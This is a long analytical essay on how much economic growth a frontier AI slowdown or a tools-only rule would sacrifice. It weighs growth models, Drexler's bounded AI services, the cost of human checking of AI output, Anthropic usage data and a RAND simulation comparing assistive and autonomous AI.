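Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. In the slides for a 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates that infinite software would make the country just 2 percent richer if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0.3, the gain is under 1 percent. His formula differs slightly from the one above because it keeps workers where they are.

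Whether displaced workers can move to other jobs matters much more when AI takes over a large share of work. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises the published version of Jones's essay, reports one of his calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, or half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent. His formula gives that result if σ is 0.2 and the displaced workers do nothing else. If they could all do the remaining work equally well, GDP would rise by about 140 percent. An accountant can't become an electrician overnight, and some never will, so the gain would probably start near the lower figure and rise over many years.

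Under either formula, partial automation raises the level of output only up to a ceiling. Once half of all tasks are free and people have adjusted, further improvements in automating those tasks add nothing. Most of the possible gain comes from automating the last tasks. When σ is near 0, automating the first half of all tasks doubles output, while going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies it by ten.

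This affects how much of the gains a slowdown would keep. Suppose a frontier slowdown limits AI to half of all tasks, and unrestricted AI would have been able to do more of them by the date in question.

| Unrestricted AI would have reached | Share kept, σ near 0 | Share kept, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent of tasks | 67% | 57% |
| 90 percent | 11% | 3% |
| 99 percent | 1% | 0.03% |

Weak links therefore support both sides. Critics of a slowdown can point to the bottom row, where it gives up nearly all the economic gains, and advocates can point to the top row. Advocates can add that the economy might stay in that situation for decades, because the last tasks are the hardest to automate.

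### How slowly growth might rise

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how long that stage might last, using a model in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. Automation and new ideas reinforce each other in the model, but σ is only 0.3. Jones and Tonetti ran the model under two different assumptions about how quickly machines improve.

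| | AI continues past patterns | All machines improve as fast as the computer industry's |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement of machines, beyond that of people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Economic growth | 2.5 percent a year by 2075 | Above 6 percent by 2030, nearly 10 percent by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13 percent above the old trend in 2060 | Unlimited before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

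The slow case is much closer to the past half-century, when computing power became about 100 million times more plentiful and US growth stayed near 2 percent. The fast case would be transformative within 15 years. Jones and Tonetti regard these cases as extremes and expect a mix of the two.

Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines can do the last few percent of tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, growth first rises and then falls back towards half a percent a year, the rate at which people are assumed to get better at their work. In the slow case, these two futures look the same for the next 75 years. Growth figures from the 2030s would therefore be little help in judging whether a slowdown was giving up explosive growth or growth that would eventually have levelled off.

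The estimates are also still changing. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti estimated that income would be 19 percent above trend in 2060, and by March they had lowered this to 13 percent. To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks each industry needs and to judge, decade by decade, how far machines had taken them over. In the January draft, they call this the weakest part of the work and warn that the results could change as they improve it.

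A slowdown starting now could reduce income in 2040 by more than 3 percent, which is roughly how far income has risen above trend by then in the slow case. The trend assumes steady growth at the old rate, and growth without AI might be slower. Jones raises the possibility that AI is the latest in a line of great inventions, after electricity and semiconductors, that were needed just to keep growth at 2 percent. If so, growth would fall below 2 percent when the inventions stopped, and a slowdown could be costly even if AI had never visibly accelerated growth.

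There is some historical support for this worry. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would have been lost. The machines would have become extremely productive, but only at a fixed set of tasks whose share of costs would have shrunk to almost nothing. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1987, about half of TFP growth in retail and software would have been lost by 2017, and a fifth in computer manufacturing.

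A frontier slowdown would be milder than this freeze, since companies could keep applying existing models to new tasks. It would resemble the freeze once they ran out of such tasks. The 87 percent is also uncertain. It falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 instead of 0.3, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the case where automation was half as fast as ChatGPT judged.

In the abstract of his essay, Jones argues from the same theory that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, because a bad actor only has to damage one link, such as the financial system. His slides include a calculation of how much avoiding such danger is worth. If people value their lives at $10 million each, as US estimates suggest, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each of them, which is more than a year's GDP per person. By that arithmetic, losing several percent of income for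 a decade would be worth accepting if a slowdown removed such a risk, though the calculation doesn't show that it would.

### Fast growth from partial automation

Epoch AI reached a very different result with GATE, a model that links investment in chips and AI development to automation and output. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) write that they had expected explosive growth to come with widespread automation, but the model changed their views. In its simulations, world output grew by more than 20 percent a year when AI had automated only 30 percent of tasks, and by more than 30 percent a year when it had automated somewhere between 50 and 70 percent.

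This is compatible with the weak-link argument, because GATE has weak links too. Its default value of σ is about 0.6, twice Jones and Tonetti's, and its automation is very fast. By the simple formula, making 30 percent of tasks free when σ is 0.6 multiplies output by about 2.4. Spread over five years, that would add about 19 percentage points to annual growth. The gain in the level of output would arrive so quickly that it looked like transformative growth, but the extra growth would fade if automation then stopped at 30 percent.

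Erdil and Besiroglu had made a similar point in 2023. If σ is one third and AI makes 90 percent of tasks free, output rises about 32-fold, which over ten years means growth of about 41 percent a year. So explosive growth doesn't strictly need complete automation, provided companies automate most tasks within a decade. Erdil and Besiroglu considered this argument weaker than their others, because nobody knows what share of tasks will stay expensive, and because computing power could run short long before AI work became free.

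Potlogea and Ho tested how much obstacles would slow growth in the model. They let AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, made investors unsure how much AI could automate, and stopped workers from moving between tasks. With all three obstacles, growth was still 12 percent a year when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew in their best years. Growth still became explosive around the point of full automation.

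GATE's predictions for the near future are much less believable. Its default run has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 50 times the Stargate project, OpenAI's $500 billion plan for data centres. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the difference. The model leaves out the time companies need to adopt AI and the robots that physical work would need, both of which would slow growth. It also leaves out growth in TFP, which would speed growth up. Such a model can support little more than the conclusion they draw, that the results are a reason to doubt anybody who is certain that explosive growth will or won't happen.

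If GATE is even roughly right about the middle of the process, a slowdown could prevent transformative growth that would otherwise arrive well before AI came close to doing every job. The loss might be smaller if existing models could take over some of that 30 percent during the slowdown, because the economy would then still get part of the surge. However, the 30 percent in GATE consists of tasks that AI can do in a worker's place, while the estimates that existing models could affect 30 or even 50 percent of tasks include many in which AI only helps a person work faster.

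### Disputes over σ and the pace of automation

The evidence for a low σ is indirect. For how easily capital as a whole replaces labour, Jones and Tonetti cite an average estimate of about 0.3 from one survey and values between 0.4 and 0.7 from more recent studies. They argue that σ between the tasks themselves must be lower, because these figures include the effect of machines taking over new tasks. They also point to computers, which have become vastly more powerful while the share of business income that pays for them has fallen from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If tasks replaced one another easily, companies would have shifted enough work to computers to raise that share. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on a different survey, which puts the value for capital and labour between 0.45 and 0.87.

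The choice matters a great deal. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the strength of the feedback between ideas and automation:

feedback ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) ÷ 3%,

where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. When the feedback is above 1, growth can eventually explode. When it is below 1, growth levels off.

| Tasks automated each year (x) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.6 |
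|---|---|---|
| 1.7 percent, the US business average since 1950 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 percent, the rate in the computer industry | 2.1 | 3.5 |

The slow simulation is almost exactly at the threshold for explosive growth. If GATE's value of σ is right, growth should eventually explode even at the historical pace of automation, though it might still take many decades.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, argues that the pace of automation matters more than σ, because once no essential task needs a person, it makes no difference how badly human labour would have limited output. He expects robots to match people at general physical work around 2030, and growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. In his view, AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when skills learned on one task began to transfer to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early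 to show much of the effect.

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep rewiring old buildings, running kindergartens and comforting patients with dementia for at least several decades. McCluskey expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of those jobs that growth depends on. The number of tasks that still need people halves about every 41 years at the historical rate, and about every 17 years at the computer industry's rate. For McCluskey to be right, companies would have to automate nearly all of those tasks that are economically important within a few years.

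His evidence is strongest for cognitive work, where the length of the tasks that AI can finish has grown quickly. The inference from this to physical work is much weaker. He thinks robot makers mainly face ordinary engineering problems and need more data and computing power, but Jones notes that self-driving cars were still spreading more than 20 years after they became a serious research project. General-purpose robots may take less time because they can build on AI that already understands instructions and scenes. Even so, a 2030 date leaves very little time for manufacturing delays.

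McCluskey accepts that growth would meet new weak links after that, such as a shortage of energy. Unlike a shortage of people, an energy shortage is something robots could help fix, by building power stations. Trammell and Korinek note that sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it, so the limit, at least for a long time, would be how quickly anyone could build power stations.

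Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the structure of Jones and Tonetti's model, which treats ideas as a single stock that improves machines across all tasks. Companies would have good reason to aim their research at whichever tasks had become the most expensive, so the weakest links might stop limiting growth sooner than history suggests. A single stock of ideas also cannot represent AI that improves AI, the loop in which r may well exceed 1. And if AI helps scientists search old results and choose better experiments, ideas might get harder to find more slowly than the model assumes.

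Coey also suggests adding digital workers as an input that investment can increase. Jones and Tonetti already let machines replace people completely in any task that machines can do cheaply enough, and a digital worker is one more kind of machine. Adding digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do tasks that other machines can't, so the effect would still depend on the pace of automation. Coey acknowledges that proposing such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

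Better data on AI's progress may not settle these disputes. The experts surveyed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Two people could see the same AI test results in 2030 and still make growth forecasts as far apart as those of Jones and McCluskey.

Coey's last objection matters most for a slowdown that leaves AI tools in use. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a better machine can take over a person's task but can't help the person do it. In practice, people often work with AI on the same task, as when a doctor uses it to check a diagnosis. If tools raised people's productivity growth in the slowest tasks from half a percent a year to 2 percent, the economy could keep growing at about 2 percent even if those tasks were never automated. That would be worth a great deal over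 several decades, but it would only match the historical growth rate. To reach 10 or 20 percent a year without replacing people, tools would have to raise productivity in those tasks by nearly that much every year.

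## Whether replacing labour requires general and autonomous systems

In growth models, output growth accelerates sharply once machines can do nearly all the tasks that people now do, but the models don't specify what kind of machines these must be. In Korinek and colleagues' model, a company assigns each instance of a task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper, so the machine that reviews contracts can be entirely different from the one that schedules deliveries. Critics of a slowdown usually assume that replacing workers requires AI that is both general and autonomous. If it doesn't, an economy might get transformative growth from thousands of specialised systems, or from tools that people supervise, and many slowdown proposals would allow both.

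### Many bounded systems in place of one

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes an economy that runs on "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a machine part, and then stops. People value AI for what it can do, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or caring for a patient, and none of these jobs requires every ability. Drexler therefore sees little reason to build one agent that has all the abilities and pursues open-ended goals.

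He compares this to how companies divide work. Chemists, accountants and engineers can train separately because their fields have little to do with one another. A single AI model can divide work in a similar way. One translation system from 2017 contained thousands of small "expert" networks and a component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the experts came to specialise in different aspects of language without being assigned them.

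The services become comprehensive because some of them build new services. Drexler pictures the economy's tasks as a floor and each service as a tile covering part of it. When no service covers a task, a slower system that uses more resources trains a new one to do it. The first use takes data and computing power, and later uses need little of either. If the training fails, automated AI research looks for a new design.

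Part of this is true by definition, because Drexler says that "comprehensive" in his model means effectively the same as "general" in AGI. A task that the services can't do is therefore a gap that nobody has filled yet. The economic effect depends on how much it costs to fill the gaps and whether the law allows it. Drexler's method relies on AI that does AI research, which Millidge's proposal and the Sanders-Casar bill would both ban. Under a frontier pause, developers could still use existing models to build specialised ones.

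A bounded task may also need broad knowledge. An excellent translator has to know some history, psychology and chemistry, even though the job is only to turn one text into another. A rule would therefore damage a translation service if it limited what the system could learn, but not if it limited what the system could do.

### A nurse's job, including the rare parts

Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* treats every job as a bundle of tasks and uses a nurse as its example. Some of the nurse's tasks stay as they are, AI helps with others or takes them over, and a few are new. The rough list below gives a hospital ward nurse's tasks and their approximate frequencies.

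| Task | How often | What a machine would need |
|---|---|---|
| Recording pulse and blood pressure | Several times a shift | Sensors and simple software |
| Writing notes for the next shift | Every shift | A language model |
| Giving medicines | Several times a shift | Dose-checking software and a robot |
| Taking a new patient's history | Most days | A language model that patients will talk to openly |
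| Helping a confused patient out of bed | Most days | A strong, gentle and very safe robot |
| Noticing that a patient looks unwell before the readings change | Now and then | Examples of what nurses notice, which hospitals seldom record |
| Responding to a cardiac arrest | A few times a year | Several systems that work together within seconds |
| Moving patients out during a fire | Perhaps once in a career | Training in simulation, since there are few real examples |
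| Nursing somebody with a previously unknown disease | Perhaps once in a career | An ability to manage without past examples |

Whether a developer would build a system for a rare task depends on how many people do the job. Suppose a task takes each nurse one hour a year, an hour costs $50 and there are 3 million nurses. Hospitals then spend $150 million a year on it, which could easily justify a $20 million system. If only 2,000 people did the job, the same task would cost their employers $100,000 a year, and the system would take 200 years to pay for itself. But if somebody could adapt an existing general model to the task for $20,000, the adaptation would pay for itself in under three months.

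Replacing labour doesn't logically require general AI, but general AI makes it much cheaper to cover rare tasks. Drexler was writing before companies built most of their AI products on a few large general models. Today a company with an unusual office task usually starts by giving one of those models instructions and some examples.

General models are already used in most kinds of office work, but they have not taken over whole jobs. According to the ratings used in Anthropic's study of labour market impacts, language models could in theory help with 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs and 90 percent in office and administrative ones. Anthropic's March Economic Index (2026) reports that by February 2026, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49 percent of jobs. But Peter McCrory, an economist at the company, said in July that Claude did not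 handle all the tasks in any job on the US Labor Department's list, according to Fortune (2026).

The tasks left over after automation can keep more people employed than their share of working hours suggests. If machines did 95 percent of a ward's work, the hospital might still need more than 5 percent of the ward's nurses, because a cardiac arrest needs several trained people at once and can happen at any time. If staff can work remotely, a company can share them across many machines, as Waymo does with the people who help cars that get stuck. This doesn't require general AI, but it doesn't work for tasks that need someone on site, such as lifting a patient during the night.

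Experienced workers seem more aware of these leftover tasks. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, Anthropic (2026) found that people with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their work that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. Asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned tasks that need judgement and knowledge of the situation. The survey is not representative, since about 30 percent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, but those users should know the technology's limits better than most.

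### New tasks and the work of coordination

Drexler's method of filling gaps works best when a new task will come up again. A bank that faces a new tax can wait a month for a specialised system because it will use the system for years. A hospital treating the first patient in an epidemic has no data to train a system on and cannot wait a month. Drexler expected people to keep supplying the most original ideas in AI research for some time, and people might also have to handle most tasks that nobody has done before.

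Somebody also has to combine what the separate services find. A blood test might show that a patient's potassium is low, while the drug chart lists a diuretic, which can lower potassium, and the patient's daughter mentions that he has stopped eating. Three services could each record one of these facts correctly without anybody noticing that the combination is dangerous. Drexler argues that coordination is a service like any other, and that a manager needs only a little of each specialist's knowledge. This is more convincing for his example of a chemical plant, where engineers and accountants can mostly work separately, than for a hospital ward.

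If the coordinating service works well, users see a single system that can do almost anything. Drexler accepts this and says the full set of services would behave much as people hope a well-behaved AGI would. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre similarly proposes that developers could combine bounded parts into a system that is general and highly capable as a whole, as long as people can monitor and control it. Regulators would then have to decide whether to judge the parts or the whole. Most of the growth from replacing labour might be legally achievable if they judged only the parts, but if they judged the whole, a set of services that ran a business without human direction could fall under Aguirre's own restrictions on AGI.

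Today's coding agents divide work as Drexler described, but they mostly use general models instead of specialised ones. Claude Code, for example, splits a job into many smaller requests that general models handle. Developers have found it easier to give one broad model many roles than to train a separate system for each, which suggests that an economy limited to narrow systems would replace labour more slowly and at greater cost. A pause that kept existing general models would avoid much of that cost.

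### Why tools tend to become agents

Drexler's services can include agents that act on their own within a bounded task. A tools-only rule would go further and keep a person in charge of every decision. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for such tools in about 2011. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and lets the driver decide whether to take it, whereas an agent would also drive the car.

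Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that competition will push developers from tools to agents. One reason is that people usually want a result, such as a completed journey or a profit, more than advice about how to get it. Another is that as the AI improves, the person who carries out its advice becomes the slowest part of the process. If a human trader accounts for half the time each trade takes, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed, a limit known as Amdahl's law.

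People can also make results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose between moves the program suggested. From about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern's other reason is that agents can become more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up. Such choices can make learning more efficient. For example, a trial that examines its results as they arrive can sometimes stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need. An agent can also choose only to answer the question, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has learned when action doesn't help.

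This second reason matters less for a tools-only rule than it might seem, because an AI system can make many of those choices without acting on the world. A tools-only rule could allow a reasoning model to decide how long to think and which documents to read before giving a person its answer. But it would lose the gains that depend on trying things out, such as running an experiment, seeing it fail and designing a better one overnight.

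Drexler agrees with Gwern that companies and armies will let AI make decisions that depend on speed, but he expects them to keep the strategic ones, because those have higher stakes and allow more time, and people can evaluate the advice. A board that spends a week considering an AI's plan for a new factory loses almost nothing by the delay. Most paid work lies between a stock trade and a board decision. It consists of many moderately important tasks in which human time is the main expense, so the value of autonomy depends largely on how much supervision each task needs.

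### How much checking limits output

Suppose an AI system does work that would take a person ten hours, and a person has to spend one hour checking it. Output per person then rises at most tenfold, even if the AI is free and works instantly, because each piece of work still takes an hour of someone's time.

| Human time for each ten hours' worth of work | Largest possible rise in output per person |
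|---|---|
| 5 hours | 2-fold |
| 1 hour | 10-fold |
| 6 minutes | 100-fold |

Mistakes lower the limit, as does the time spent writing instructions. If one piece in ten fails the check and the person has to redo it by hand, the average human time per piece doubles to two hours and the limit falls to fivefold.

A tenfold rise in output per person over 20 years would add about 12 percent a year to growth, so the need for checking does not by itself rule out transformative growth from tools. But the tenfold rise would have to apply to nearly all work. If half of the work allowed a tenfold rise and the other half only a twofold one, and the economy needed both in fixed proportions, output per person would rise 3.3-fold, or about 6 percent a year over 20 years. Growth would also stop once people were using the tools as efficiently as they could, unless checking got faster. To sustain growth of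 20 percent a year, the time spent on each check would have to fall by a sixth every year. After 20 years, a check that once took an hour would take less than two minutes, which would leave the person doing hardly any checking.

Some of Anthropic's own employees may be approaching such a limit. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the AI agents employees had started worked six hours for every hour the employees worked themselves. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If that output doubled, reading it would take the whole week.

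Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents instead of reading everything. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that managing agents rose from 10 to 22 percent of their work and that agents spent about 80 percent of session time waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that the median employee also spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year ago.

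The waiting may not be a problem in itself. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business, and an idle agent costs little. But the long waits suggest that human attention limits output more than computing power does.

Lighter checking does not seem to have hurt Anthropic's software so far. Each engineer produced 5.1 times as many code changes as in December 2025, and engineers deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code written by people. However, deletions and reversals only reflect mistakes that somebody has noticed, and the number of code changes is a crude measure of useful output. Anthropic also sells the agents and employs unusually skilled users, so other companies might need more supervision to get the same results.

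### When checking is much cheaper than doing

Mathematical proof is the work best suited to a tool. A proof might take years to find, but once it is written in Lean, a computer can check every step. A mathematician then only has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the intended one. Many scheduling and design problems also have good solutions that are hard to find but easy to test against the requirements. In such work, a person could supervise far more than ten times as much output as before.

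Software is a slightly weaker case. Automated tests can run thousands of checks in seconds, but they only catch failures that somebody thought to test for. A payroll program can pass every test and still underpay workers who move house mid-month.

Checking an AI's answer takes a lot of work when a person needs nearly as much knowledge to judge it as to produce it. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), McCrory said that Claude can put together a broad overview of research in minutes, but that the overview's value depends on whether the user can evaluate it. He added that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks people give it. Omissions are especially hard to catch. A lawyer can quickly confirm that every case in a brief exists, but may have to repeat the research to find out whether it omits the most important one. Evidence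 of whether a hiring decision or business strategy was right may take years to arrive.

Usage data fit this pattern. According to the June Economic Index, Claude produces 1.34 times as much per reply in work typical of better-paid occupations as in work typical of the lowest-paid group. But users also exchange 1.53 times as many messages with it. So far, people seem to put more of their own effort into the most valuable work.

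AI could take over some of the checking too. Drexler suggests that independent systems compete to produce proposals and criticise one another's work. He also distinguishes between people who take part in every step and people who only guide or monitor. If one system found most of another's errors, a person might need to look only at the cases where they disagreed. Output per person could then rise far beyond tenfold. The cost of a tools-only rule would depend heavily on whether such limited checking counted legally as human supervision.

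### How people use AI now

In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77 percent of business use through its API followed an automation pattern, compared with about half of use on the Claude.ai website. An API lets a company's software send requests to the model, often without anyone reading each reply.

Later figures do not show a steady move towards automation. Anthropic found in its January 2026 report that augmentation had risen to just over half of conversations on Claude.ai, while automation still dominated the API. By February, augmentation on Claude.ai had reached 53 percent, up from 52 percent in November, according to PPC Land. The automated share of API use fell sharply over the same months. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified, so it may not mean people were supervising more. Claude Code made up a growing share of API traffic, and Anthropic's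 system labels the small requests within each coding job as separate tasks.

None of these percentages measures the share of use that a tools-only rule would stop. Anthropic counts a conversation as automated if the user asks Claude to complete a task with little further input, and its examples include "translate this document". Someone who asks for a translation and reads it is still using a tool. The rule would mainly affect work that runs without a person, such as sales outreach, automated trading and answering billing questions. The first two each at least doubled their share of API use between November and February.

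Anthropic's June report has better evidence of autonomy. It describes a shift from conversations to long tasks that Claude does by itself. When people write a blog post or article, the median conversation in the chat products has 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session has a single human prompt. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude's autonomy averages 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, and about two-thirds of the difference comes from people delegating more of the same work.

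Only part of this gap comes from stronger models. Among conversations that used Sonnet, a mid-range Anthropic model, Claude Code sessions still scored 0.26 points higher on autonomy. Much of the additional autonomy therefore comes from the software around the model, which companies could keep improving during a frontier pause.

Users do not always want less supervision. In the March data, people who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task and more likely to work through it with Claude. Their conversations also succeeded more often. Early users may already have been more skilled, but the result is a reason to doubt that every tool will become an agent. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI. The companies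 reported few layoffs but less hiring, which suggests that AI is replacing some labour even where people remain in charge.

### The extra cost of a tools-only rule

A tools-only rule would withdraw today's coding agents and force companies to put people back into customer service that now runs automatically. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI had raised US productivity by 0.3 to 0.4 percent by mid-2026. That gain is worth roughly $100 billion a year. The immediate loss from the rule would be smaller, because people could do much of the same work with assistants. A freeze at today's frontier would not cause this loss.

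Suppose ten hours' worth of work takes one hour of human time with an agent available today, six minutes with a future agent, and five hours with a tool that a person directs step by step. Output per person on such tasks could rise 100-fold without restrictions, tenfold under a frontier freeze and twofold under a strict tools-only rule. The difference between the freeze and the tools-only rule could then grow, because companies could still reduce the one hour during a freeze through better software and experience, whereas the tools-only rule would still require the five hours even if developers trained far more reliable models.

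Aguirre's version would be less strict. He wants people to be "deeply and centrally involved" and to keep the important decisions, but he would allow some autonomy if developers could guarantee limits on what a system might do. They would have to give a probability of failure and a good reason to believe it, ideally a mathematical proof. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but they can't yet do this for a general coding agent. Aguirre's rule would therefore probably exclude today's agents, though it might eventually allow their successors.

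How much output a tools-only rule sacrificed would also depend on how carefully people did the required checking. Gwern cites signs that pressure to fly more missions was leading the people who oversee American military drones to approve decisions with little scrutiny. Under a tools-only rule, a company could likewise pay somebody to approve whatever the AI proposed. It would keep most of the output it gets from agents, but the rule would provide very little of the human control it was meant to secure.

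## RAND's comparison of assistive and autonomous AI

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND study, estimates how much output an economy would lose over 20 years under a tools-only rule. It compares two imagined futures. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI can do any job at least as well as a person, and companies can create as many AI workers as their computers can run. The study treats these as extremes, and the real future might fall between them. By 2045, AI adds only about 1 percent as much output in Tool World as in Agent World. Much of that gap follows from the model's assumptions about what tools can do.

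### The two economies in equations

Both economies start in 2025 with the same output, workforce, equipment and technology. In Tool World, output is

Y = K<sup>α</sup> × (A × H)<sup>1−α</sup>,

where K is the stock of machines and buildings, H is the number of human workers and A is the level of technology. The exponent α, set at 0.35, is capital's share of income. AI does not appear in this equation. In Agent World, output is

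Y = K<sup>α</sup> × [A × (H + ωN)]<sup>1−α</sup>,

where N is the number of AI agents and ω is the number of people whose work each agent does. The model simply adds agents to people, which means that an agent can replace a worker at anything.

Technology improves through research in both worlds. The yearly increase in A is

λ × R × A<sup>φ</sup>,

where R is research effort and φ, set at 0.45, determines how existing knowledge affects the search for more. The constant λ makes TFP grow by 0.9 percent in 2025. In Tool World, R = (1 + t) × S, where S is the number of human researchers and t is the boost they get from AI. If t is 0.5, 100 researchers with AI find as many new ideas as 150 without it. In Agent World, R = S + pM, where M is the number of agents doing research and each is worth p human researchers.

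The number of agents depends on investment. Each year the economy spends a fixed share of its output on computing hardware, and each unit of hardware runs a certain number of agents. The agents raise output, which pays for more hardware and therefore more agents. The price of hardware falls by 15 percent a year, to about 4 percent of its 2025 level by 2045. From a take-off date between 2026 and 2030, agents can also help make more agents. By 2045 this could let a unit of hardware run 1.4 to 26 times as many agents as at the start.

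Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, each time with a different combination of values for the uncertain quantities. The report grades the evidence for each quantity. It rates capital's share of income and population growth as well established, but almost none of the quantities related to AI.

| Quantity | Range | Grade in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Boost that tools give a researcher (t) | 10 to 90 percent | Weakly grounded |
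| Share of GDP invested in computing | 0.3 to 10 percent | Weakly grounded |
| People whose ordinary work one agent does (ω) | 1 to 10 | Highly speculative |
| Researchers that one agent is worth (p) | 1 to 20 | Highly speculative |
| Agents per unit of computing | 0.00001 to 0.01 | Highly speculative |
| Earliest year in which agents can multiply themselves | 2026 to 2030 | Pure speculation |
| Strength of that effect as computing gets cheaper | 0.1 to 1.0 | Pure speculation |
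| Change in φ as agents take over research | −0.03 to 0.03 | Pure speculation |

Averages over the 1,000 runs therefore depend on how wide these ranges are and how the draws are spread within them, and should not be read as forecasts. For example, the number of agents per unit of computing can vary by a factor of 1,000. Its median is about 0.005 if the draws are spread evenly across the range, but about 0.0003 if they are spread evenly across powers of ten.

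### What the simulations found

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean GDP in 2045, relative to no AI | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

If Agent World is the unrestricted path and Tool World is the slowdown, the share of gains kept in 2045 is

(1.03 − 1) ÷ (3.68 − 1) ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 percent. By median growth rates, tools keep 0.2 of the 2.8 extra points, or about 7 percent.

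The 1 percent figure is low partly because a few extreme runs raise Agent World's average. In some runs, its economy ends up several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World's. If a single run ended with an economy 1,000 times as large as the one without AI, it would add 1 to the average multiple across all 1,000 runs. An agent economy that grew at the median rate of 4.6 percent would be only 1.72 times as large as the economy without AI by 2045. Tool World's 3 percent gain would then be about 4 percent of the agent economy's 72 percent gain.

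In most runs, Agent World starts to pull ahead of Tool World within 10 to 15 years. Tool World did better in about 2 percent of runs, where computing was scarce and the agents were inefficient, but its lead averaged only 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. In the model's research equations, tools make human researchers more productive in Tool World but not in Agent World, so Tool World does more research if there are very few agents. In reality, a company with access to agents could also use them as assistants, so these runs are probably a quirk of the model.

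### Why tools add so little

In Tool World, AI directly helps only researchers, who make up about 0.5 percent of the workforce in 2025. Other workers benefit only through the researchers' discoveries. In this model, output does not rise when a customer support agent resolves 14 percent more issues with a chatbot, as in the trials described earlier, or when a lawyer uses AI to draft a contract in half the time.

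Growth accounting treats these direct savings as the main effect of AI, whether it assists workers or replaces them. In the middle scenario from Korinek and colleagues, TFP in 2030 is 3.1 percent above the path without AI. AI's help with research accounts for only about 0.1 points of that gain, and cheaper tasks account for nearly all the rest. Research would matter more by 2045 because discoveries accumulate over decades, and Korinek and colleagues consider their estimate of this effect a likely lower bound. Tool World still leaves out the direct savings from cheaper tasks, which are the largest effect in their results.

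Sytsma notes that Tool World's extra 0.2 points of growth are close to Daron Acemoglu's low estimate of what AI will add. But Acemoglu's estimate comes from cost savings on ordinary tasks, and according to AI Frontiers, he thinks AI can affect only about 5 percent of output. The two estimates measure different gains, so their similarity does not confirm either one. If both are right, the benefit of tools is their sum, roughly double either estimate.

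To see how much the omission could matter, suppose that by 2045 tools also raise output directly by helping people do their ordinary work, while Agent World's output stays the same.

| Direct gain from tools by 2045 | Share kept, against Agent World's mean GDP | Share kept, against its median growth |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in the model | 1% | 4% |
| 10 percent | 5% | 18% |
| 25 percent | 11% | 40% |
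| 50 percent | 20% | 76% |

The formula from the section on existing models suggests which rows are plausible. If people used today's models on every suitable task, TFP might rise by about 6 percent. Full use would raise it by about 27 percent with the savings and range of tasks in the extreme scenario for 2030, but those savings come mostly from automation, and people working with tools might not match them. The adjustment slightly favours tools, because human workers in Agent World would get some of the direct help too.

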